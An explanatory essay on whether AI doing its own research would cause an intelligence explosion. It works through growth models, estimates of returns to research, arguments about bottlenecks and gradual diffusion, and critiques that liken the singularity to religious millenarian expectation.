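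This changes if AI supplies all the research effort. If the stock of computers stays fixed, R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means that r = λ/β is larger than 1. The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At r = 1.25, doubling the effort produces 1.25 doublings of software. Each doubling of software supplies another doubling of effort, so each doubling of effort leads to more than one further doubling.

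Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.25, β is 0.8 and the factor is about 0.87, so the second doubling takes about ten and a half months and the sixth takes six months. At r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and the factor is about 1.19, so the second doubling takes more than fourteen months and the fifth takes two years.

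| Doublings of A completed | Months at r = 1.25 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 46 | 60 | 87 |
| 10 | 70 | 120 | 295 |
| 20 | 87 | 240 | 1,966 |
| Infinitely many | 93 | never | never |

Twenty doublings make the software about a million times better. They take a little over seven years at r = 1.25 and about 164 years at r = 0.8, so a modest error in estimating r can change the forecast from an explosion to slow progress.

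### Why the infinity belongs to the model

At r = 1.25, the equation gives an infinite A after about 93 months, and the 126th doubling takes less than a second. No one could design, train and test a new AI system in that time, so the equation must stop describing events well before the 93 months are up. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone working on these models believes capability will become infinite. He compares them with models of exponential growth, which often describe the early part of a process very accurately, until some limit slows the growth and the curve becomes S-shaped. If AI improved a millionfold along a hyperbolic curve and then levelled off, the model would still have described the most important part correctly.

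Ord also points out that the curve can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the generation time, the time it takes to go from one AI system to its successor, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it never falls below six months, at most twenty generations fit into ten years, and A stays finite at every date however large each improvement is. Most of the published equations leave out generation time because they treat improvement as a continuous flow. Ord concludes that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than these equations imply.

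A singularity may not occur even if each doubling takes less time than the last. In the worked example, the doubling times (12, 10.4, 9.1 and so on) always shrink by the same fraction, so their sum is finite and A becomes infinite within that time. If they shrank roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, their sum would grow without limit, and A would never become infinite. Ord shows that the equation dA/dt = A log A produces growth of this kind, called double exponential. It eventually grows faster than any ordinary exponential and would be dramatic to live through, but it has no mathematical singularity.

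### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the acceleration of progress differently. In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", he argued that each stage of biological or technological evolution uses the products of the stage before it and so goes faster. In his account, each technology eventually stops improving, but another takes its place and the overall trend continues. He traced the falling price of computing from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He also held that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, but the resulting double exponential curve still doesn't become infinite at any date.

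The law covers technology as a whole, and people are part of the loop throughout. Nothing special has to happen when AI systems start doing AI research, because their work is one more way for technology to speed up technology. In the growth model that moment matters a great deal, because human effort sets the pace until then and the pace depends on r afterwards. This difference creates the conflict that Yudkowsky noticed between extending a historical curve and expecting an intelligence explosion.

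Historical curves are weak evidence for Kurzweil's explanation, because the number of researchers grew as technology improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on industries from farming to semiconductors, which found that steady growth required ever more research effort. Better technology did not make further discoveries easy enough to keep up the pace by itself. This counts against the idea that technology in general accelerates by itself, but much less against an intelligence explosion, in which AI would supply the growing research effort that people supplied before.

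### Estimates of the returns to research

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published two studies of what would happen if AI took over AI research completely. In the first, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the returns to research on AI software might be high enough for progress to accelerate even with no additional computer chips. In the second, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimated those returns in more detail and simulated the resulting progress.

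Their starting point is an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI for computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency with which they could train a vision system doubled about 1.4 times. Davidson and Houlden then made a series of adjustments:

| Consideration | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
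| More efficient training also gives more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get ever larger machines, each with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is only slightly above 1, and several of the adjustments are larger than the difference. For example, to get from 1.4 to 2.8, Davidson and Houlden had to decide how many extra AI workers a more capable system is worth. They chose to multiply by 2, between the 1.7 or so suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Had they used 1.7, the final figure would be about 1.0, the border between speeding up and slowing down. On the other hand, Epoch's preliminary work on language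 models suggested a starting value somewhat higher than 1.4, but they left this out as too speculative.

They treat r as uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 58 per cent of it lies above 1. That is why they say progress would probably accelerate after AI takes over the research, with a chance of about 60 per cent. The percentage therefore reflects their judgement of how far off their central estimate might be, and it cannot be checked against experience because no one has observed such a takeover.

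*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects more sharply to counting a better AI system as a larger number of copies. If quality always converted into quantity, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and that is hard to believe. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Ord writes, relatedly, that the usual models describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research on making themselves more intelligent.

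### How large and how fast an explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much mental labour but no more chips for running experiments. In a simple economic model, this makes software progress about 15 times as fast as before. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. Because earlier and weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements, Davidson and Houlden settled on a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They assume that software had recently been doubling about every three months, so at the median the first doubling after the replacement would take about eleven days.

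The simulation also needs an upper limit on improvement. To estimate it, they compared the computing power needed to train such an AI system with a rough estimate of the computation a human brain performs in thirty years of learning, then guessed how far the best possible learner might surpass the brain. They estimated a further improvement of 6 to 16 powers of ten, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They call this a "massive remaining uncertainty", and much of the estimate is guesswork.

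As software approaches the ceiling, the model lowers r in equal steps until it reaches zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, and progress then slows. Before that point, progress accelerates more gently than in the worked example above, because Davidson and Houlden assume that researchers duplicate much of one another's work, and that mental labour accounts for only half of software progress and experiments for the rest. At their median values, each doubling initially takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before, compared with 13 per cent in the example.

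They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges and found a chance of about 60 per cent that AI would make at least three years of progress within one year, and about 20 per cent that it would make at least ten. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months were about 40 and 10 per cent. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, from ChatGPT. They think thirty years of progress in one year is out of reach unless AI research changes fundamentally.

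These results depend heavily on the assumed initial jump in speed. The paper attributes half of recent progress to chips, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress. A sixfold increase in speed sustained for a year would be enough, and the chance of drawing at least six from the assumed range is about 60 per cent. Ten years of overall progress would require a twentyfold increase, and the chance of drawing at least that is about 17 per cent. Both percentages nearly match the results of the full simulation, so cases in which progress later accelerates presumably balance those in which it slows. A reader who doubts that replacing the researchers would speed up the work sixfold therefore has reason to doubt the headline result, whatever the value of r.

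Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Holding the number of chips fixed probably makes the forecast too conservative, since a company with such AI systems could earn money and buy more chips. They also ran a version in which each new AI system must be trained before it can contribute. In that version, they assumed that engineers would use part of every software gain to shorten training runs, halving their length each time the pace of progress doubled. The results hardly changed. In Ord's terms, this assumption lets the generation time keep shrinking, and he expects an explosion to end when the generation time can shrink no further.

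### Measuring the loop in 2026

The Forethought studies start from complete automation, which has not happened. Cunningham and eight other economists ask how strong the feedback is now, while people and AI systems share the work. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities keep rising faster even if nobody adds more researchers or chips. Their condition for this is that the product of three effects is greater than 1: how much extra research effort a more capable AI system supplies, how much that effort improves the algorithms, and how much better algorithms raise capability.

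They quantify the condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI model's results on many tests into a single score. They calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived has been around 9 per cent per point. The loop is therefore currently too weak to sustain itself, though they see ample evidence that it is getting stronger.

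This is consistent with Davidson and Houlden's estimate that r is probably above 1. When AI does only part of the research, a better AI system adds less than proportionately to total research effort, so the loop can be weak even if it would be strong after full automation. The 9 per cent figure is also rough. Two members of the group, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, work at METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems. In a METR note (2026), they called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

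*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further research becomes harder. As in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the threshold for an explosion is 1. In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, making researchers more productive in general speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. AI progress could therefore be very fast without being explosive, and an observer could not tell from the speed alone whether it was explosive. The number can also fall back below 1 as research gets harder, which would end the explosion.

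Cunningham and colleagues also return to Chalmers's worry that gains in one ability may not bring gains in others. The loop requires AI systems that are good at improving algorithms, a task whose results a computer can often check quickly. AI might improve rapidly at this task and in similar fields, such as parts of mathematics and programming, but much less in work where answers are hard to check or training data are scarce. AI software would then improve at an accelerating rate, while growth in the wider economy might hardly change.

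## The view that progress will remain gradual

People who expect gradual progress usually accept that AI will keep improving, and many accept that machines may one day match human intelligence. They doubt that progress will keep speeding up once AI does the research. Some think each discovery makes the next one harder, while others think a slow step, such as running experiments, will limit the overall pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect the main delay to occur outside the laboratory, because people and organisations take decades to put a new technology to use.

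### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave an early version of the argument from difficulty. In October 2011, he and his colleague Mark Greaves published an article in MIT Technology Review disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their reasoning. Machine intelligence requires software as well as fast hardware. People could produce that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves concluded that none of these approaches would lead to human-level AI by 2045.

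Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the complexity brake. As scientists study the brain more closely, they find more variation in its neurons and have more to explain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves as writing that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Even a complete map would not be enough to simulate the brain. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird. An anatomical diagram shows where every part is, but an engineer who wants to simulate flight must also know how the parts work together.

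In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay. One argument in the book bears on the complexity brake. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of data, from which Kurzweil inferred that the brain's basic design cannot be endlessly complicated. The inference is shaky, because short instructions can produce a structure that is very hard to understand.

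In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. But they would still have to know which features of a brain the scan must capture. And as Chalmers pointed out, copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent.

The strongest reply is that engineers later trained large neural networks on text and other data without first explaining the brain, much as people built aeroplanes without simulating a bird. The difficulty of neuroscience is therefore weak evidence about the pace of AI. However, AI research itself may still get harder as researchers use up the simpler ideas.

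### S-curves and Kurzweil's chart

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, argues that every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve. He made the case in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. In the standard S-curve, called the logistic curve, growth slows as a quantity approaches a ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99 per cent of its original rate, so growth at that stage looks exponential.

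The philosopher David Thorstad discusses the example of world population in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for part of that time the growth looked hyperbolic. A well-known model from 1960 implied an infinite population by 2026. The actual population that year is a little over eight billion, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

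The early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about where the ceiling is. Growth that will stop at a thousand times today's level looks almost the same now as growth that will stop at a million times. Modis therefore has good reason to expect AI to level off eventually, but much less reason to expect this near the human level. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns already allows for individual technologies levelling off, since new ones replace them. In the population example, prosperity once led to more surviving children, and growth slowed when prosperous people began to choose smaller families. A critic who applies this example to AI should explain which link in AI research would break in a similar way.

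Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with shorter gaps between more recent events. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil answered by plotting fifteen lists from other sources, with similar results.

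The writer Kevin Kelly raised a deeper objection in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". The chart measures time backwards from the present, so it points to the present whenever someone draws it. Suppose a person picks one event from ten billion years ago, one from a billion, and so on down to ten years ago. The gap after each event is nine-tenths of its age, so the points form a straight line, whatever the events were. A scholar in 1500 who knew recent history in more detail than ancient history would have drawn much the same line, ending in 1500. Using fifteen lists does not solve this problem if modern authors compiled them all.

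Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, said that by "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, not a point of infinity. This answers the complaint that exponential curves never become infinite, but the chart still depends on when it is drawn.

Modis had himself collected thirteen lists of milestones for a 2002 paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He fitted an S-curve to them and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. He also inferred that the universe is about halfway through its life. Lists of memorable events are weak evidence for a claim that large, and neither man's curve deserves much weight. The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on the chart, because it draws on estimates of the returns to research, which come from different data.

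### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad concedes more than Allen did. For the sake of argument, he accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow exponentially or hyperbolically until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds a mouse's.

He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that it has happened for a short time, is not enough, because rapid growth often dies down. His other premises are reasons to expect it to do so here:

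- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers make the easy discoveries.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Resources and physical laws limit improvement. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing capacity that supports it.

For the last premise, Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, people used exponentially more computing power over time but got roughly linear improvements. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

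These results depend partly on the units. In chess, the Elo rating is a logarithmic scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A player who steadily gains 400 rating points per decade multiplies those odds by ten each decade, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. In 2024 Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially. METR has since offered a candidate, the length of task that an AI model can complete, which has doubled every few months in recent years. But both sides face the problem of units, since people who expect an explosion can also choose a scale that makes progress look dramatic. The growth model avoids some of this difficulty by measuring software by how much research it can do.

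Thorstad also examines two defences of the singularity. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from an early moment in computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but still unable to design a computer, so greater intelligence need not bring greater design ability.

Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom models the growth rate of intelligence as design effort, which he calls optimisation power, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance is constant and hyperbolic when recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In Bostrom's example of hyperbolic growth, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He supports the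 assumption of falling recalcitrance by asking readers to imagine that AI doubles in capacity every 18 months with constant effort, roughly as Moore's law and software progress would suggest. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance increased.

That conclusion does not follow for hardware. The effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors added per year rose about three million times over the period, so the effort needed to add one transistor to a chip fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Thorstad is right that Bostrom overlooked the growth in effort, but recalcitrance fell steeply even when that growth is counted. Thorstad's better objection is that the number of transistors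 on a chip does not measure intelligence.

In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Tom Davidson and a co-author defend the singularity hypothesis by dividing it into a strong version and a weak one. They argue that the weak version faces much less serious objections but is nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could still bring safety-relevant changes in a short time. This largely concedes Thorstad's doubts about growth continuing across many orders of magnitude. It also makes his demand for extraordinary evidence less pressing, because predicting a few years of progress in one year is less extraordinary than predicting a machine as far above us as we are above mice.

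### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The main evidence for Thorstad's premise about ideas comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. To estimate that number, they divide spending on research by the wage of highly skilled workers. Money spent on equipment therefore counts as if it had been spent on hiring more researchers.

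Moore's law is their most striking case. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35 per cent a year, but the effective number of researchers working on chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Growth per researcher therefore fell by nearly 7 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. Thorstad cites similar findings in other fields. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.

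Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same pattern, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher. He compares research to fishing in a pond without replacing the fish, where the easy ones are caught first. AI systems may be better at handling large amounts of knowledge, and he accepts that this would remove one cause of the decline, but the remaining discoveries would still be the harder ones.

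However, falling research productivity does not settle whether an explosion will occur. In the growth model, productivity falls whenever β is above zero, but r is above 1 whenever β is below λ. If λ is 1, both are true for any β between 0 and 1. In that range, ideas get harder to find, but better software adds to the research effort faster than the difficulty increases.

Moore's law is the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, yet its returns to research were far above the threshold for explosive growth. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density (an r of about 5). Progress did not explode because transistors cannot design chips by themselves, so people had to supply the growing effort.

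Other fields look less favourable. Thorstad reports that spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. If yields were initially rising by about 2 per cent a year, r would be roughly 0.6. A critic would have to show that research on AI software is more like research on crops than on chips, or that r will fall below 1 before the process has gone far. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is 1.2 and declines as software improves, so it could fall below 1 early.

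The model also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research effort. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a commenter objected that identical copies of an AI system lack the varied ideas and backgrounds of different people. Davidson's co-author asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented AI researcher. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that hired more people would have to accept weaker candidates as the pool ran down. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava might be worth as much as the same number of different researchers, but thought that a whole company of Avas would share all her blind spots. The answer probably depends on how different the copies can become, and there is no evidence about this from human researchers because they can't be duplicated.

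### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A bottleneck limits progress even if ideas don't get harder to find. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work 100 times faster but doesn't change the other 10. The project now takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. Even if AI did the 90 days of work instantly, the project would still take 10 days.

| Share of the work that becomes 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
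|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times |

Thorstad thinks some bottlenecks are likely to remain, an argument he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Software researchers may already be close to the best possible versions of some algorithms. To improve hardware, people must mine materials, build factories and generate power, and he finds it implausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

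People who expect an explosion can accept the arithmetic and still expect a large change. A ninefold speed-up is slightly more than the median of 8 that Davidson and Houlden assumed, and if it lasted, nine years of progress would take one. They can also argue that the slow share of the work may shrink, because researchers can redesign their projects to rely less on slow steps. But a fixed bottleneck rules out endless acceleration. Once the fast steps take almost no time, speeding them up further gains almost nothing, and progress slows again if ideas keep getting harder to find.

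### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

A company could avoid the delays in building hardware by improving only its software. But AI researchers test many ideas by training models, which requires computing power. If the number of chips stayed fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Whether this would happen depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the research effort F that a company gets from compute K and labour L:

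F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight given to compute. Suppose γ is one half, K and L both start at 1, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises just under twofold, and more labour can never double it. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and an explosion requires returns to research above 1, as in the growth model. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could set one off without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

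To estimate σ, they used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. In their baseline specification, σ is 2.58, so when wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises about sixfold. On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips need not prevent an explosion.

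The other specification counts experiments near the scale of the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment requires more compute, so a company can buy many more chips without running many more experiments. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The economic model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. Data from the same companies over the same years thus support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an input to research.

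The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption, which keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The baseline estimate is also less stable than they suggest. They describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but when they calculate the price of compute differently, the estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

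Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. A company that can extrapolate from experiments at a thousandth of the largest scale can run a thousand times as many. If AI researchers became steadily better at such extrapolation, they could loosen the bottleneck without more chips, unless some results appear only at full scale. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* left bottlenecks in experimental compute out of its model and cited Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that these bottlenecks could limit progress.

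### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people will remain in control of it. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI systems. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

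They expect a slow transformation because an invention must pass through several stages before it changes how people live. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from innovation, when companies turn those methods into products such as a code editor. Diffusion follows as people adopt the products and then adapt their habits and organisations to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. Electricity followed this pattern. Factories made large gains from electric motors only about four decades after the first power stations, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around the motors.

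Narayanan and Kapoor reject a "fast takeoff", but their essay's stated aim is "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and they do not answer the arguments for a fast takeoff point by point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they explained that their thesis does not depend on AI models being disappointing. Even an excellent model could take decades to change most workplaces. Interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, apparently because some readers found the model underwhelming. Narayanan and Kapoor said that anyone who changed their mind for this reason may have misunderstood the essay.

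In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement". One section of the talk was titled "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement". He thought people should take the possibility seriously, but expected the usual obstacles to persist. O'Reilly quotes his view that recursive self-improvement would follow the patterns of earlier technologies because diffusion is the real bottleneck.

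*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's readership, but it is not evidence against the essay's argument. A better objection is that AI research needs very little diffusion. A company can use a new AI system for its own research on the day the system finishes training, without waiting for hospitals, schools or regulators to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that the economy will change slowly, but it gives little reason to expect slow progress within AI companies.

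## The view that the singularity is a religious expectation

Critics who compare the singularity with religious expectation make three claims. The first is that the singularity resembles the Second Coming, since both are imagined as an imminent and total transformation that defeats death. The second is that people believe in the singularity because they fear death or want their lives to have meaning. The third is that the idea came from Christianity or another religious tradition and lost its religious vocabulary over time.

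Critics need different evidence for each claim. They can show a likeness of form by comparing two texts. To show motive, they need to know something about the believers, and to show descent, they need a chain of people who read or taught one another. Similar stories can arise independently, so a likeness of form does not establish descent.

### Norman Cohn's five features

In 1957, the historian Norman Cohn published *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, a study of medieval sects that expected the end of the world. He defined millenarian movements by the salvation they hoped for, which had to be collective, terrestrial, imminent, total and miraculous. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* describes a future with some, but not all, of these features.

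Cohn used "collective" to mean that the faithful would enjoy salvation as a group. Kurzweil writes about what "we" will become and expects "our intelligence" to fill the universe, so the change is collective in scale. But his scheme has no equivalent of the faithful, because a person who thought his book was nonsense could use the same technology and live just as long as a person who admired it.

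A terrestrial salvation happens on this earth rather than in heaven. Kurzweil's prediction fits this description well. The transformation he expects begins in laboratories and human bodies and later spreads through the physical universe. He also expects people to spend much of their time in virtual worlds, but physical computers would run those worlds.

An imminent salvation is one that comes both soon and suddenly. Kurzweil's book predicted the singularity for 2045, forty years after its publication, which was soon enough that many readers could hope to see it. His prediction fits "suddenly" less well, because he derives the date from a smooth curve and expects people to merge with machines gradually in the decades before.

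A salvation is total only if the new order is "no mere improvement on the present but perfection itself". Kurzweil predicts a sweeping change, in which matter itself becomes intelligent and "our mortality will be in our own hands". But he also writes that the singularity will not bring infinite computation or memory, and he devotes a chapter to the dangers of the new technologies.

Finally, Cohn's millenarians expected supernatural help, and Kurzweil expects none. He relies on engineers and on his law of accelerating returns.

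Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that millenarian sects are a poor match for modern fears about technology, partly because those fears involve no supernatural agent. Cohn did not treat this difference as decisive. According to the British Academy's *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn*, he traced the apocalyptic beliefs of Nazi and Communist movements to medieval heresy, and Communists expected history to bring about the change that earlier believers had expected from God. Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of new religious movements, has since widened the definition of millenarianism. According to CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), she includes salvation in heaven as well as on earth, and "secular" cases such as groups that expect extraterrestrials to intervene.

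Svenungsson points out in *Millenarianism* that scholars use the word in so many ways that any exact definition must be partly stipulative. Kurzweil qualifies as a millenarian if the definition is wide enough to cover Marxists and flying-saucer groups, but "millenarian" then no longer implies "religious" in the ordinary sense. It means little more than that he expects a vast and happy change soon, so applying the word to him does less to support the critic's argument.

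### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison of texts, between popular books about AI and ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three elements in the ancient writings: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and purified bodies in which to live there. He later added dualism, a sharp division of reality into good and bad parts.

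His main modern texts are four books, two by Kurzweil and two by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) proposed that people could "upload" their minds into machines. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, matches them with the ancient writings roughly as follows:

| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good against evil | The valuable mind against the body that holds it back |
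| Alienation | Evil powers make good people suffer | People learn slowly, forget quickly and soon die |
| New world | God's kingdom, free of evil | A virtual world, and later a thinking cosmos |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Machine bodies, and later none at all |

Moravec and Kurzweil also suggest that the dead could return, as simulations that future minds make so exact that they would be as good as the originals. Both men think that a person is a pattern and not a particular body. Geraci adds that nearly all these authors reject the God of Judaism and Christianity.

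The match is close, but Geraci chose the authors who fit best, and he notes exceptions even among their allies. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. The categories fit other versions of the singularity badly. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion includes no new bodies or resurrected dead, and it doesn't depend on anyone feeling alienated. Geraci's comparison therefore applies more to what Kurzweil and Moravec hope to get from superintelligence than to the prediction that it will come.

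Geraci also argues that transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, is a religion under a reasonable definition. He uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human "with respect to the superhuman and the subhuman". Transhumanists do this constantly, but so do people who argue about the rights of apes, and few would call them religious for it.

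Geraci's argument depends little on whether the predictions are accurate. He wants people to notice how far religious hopes have influenced public discussion and funding. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind, and Kurzweil had spoken to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill. But when Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these claims. He accepts that robotics research mostly doesn't depend on them.

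### The Rapture

Many American evangelicals expect the Rapture, when Christ will lift living believers into the air to meet him. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, a persistent critic of singularity beliefs, complained in 2010 that books about the singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture were in evangelical bookshops.

Christians have made the same comparison. First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, published the day before some believers expected the Second Coming, listed the parallels for transhumanists who were laughing at the date. Both events are expected to happen at a specific moment, begin a new age, defeat death and give people immortal bodies. Some transhumanists also hope to "uplift" animals until they can act morally, which parallels the lion lying down with the lamb.

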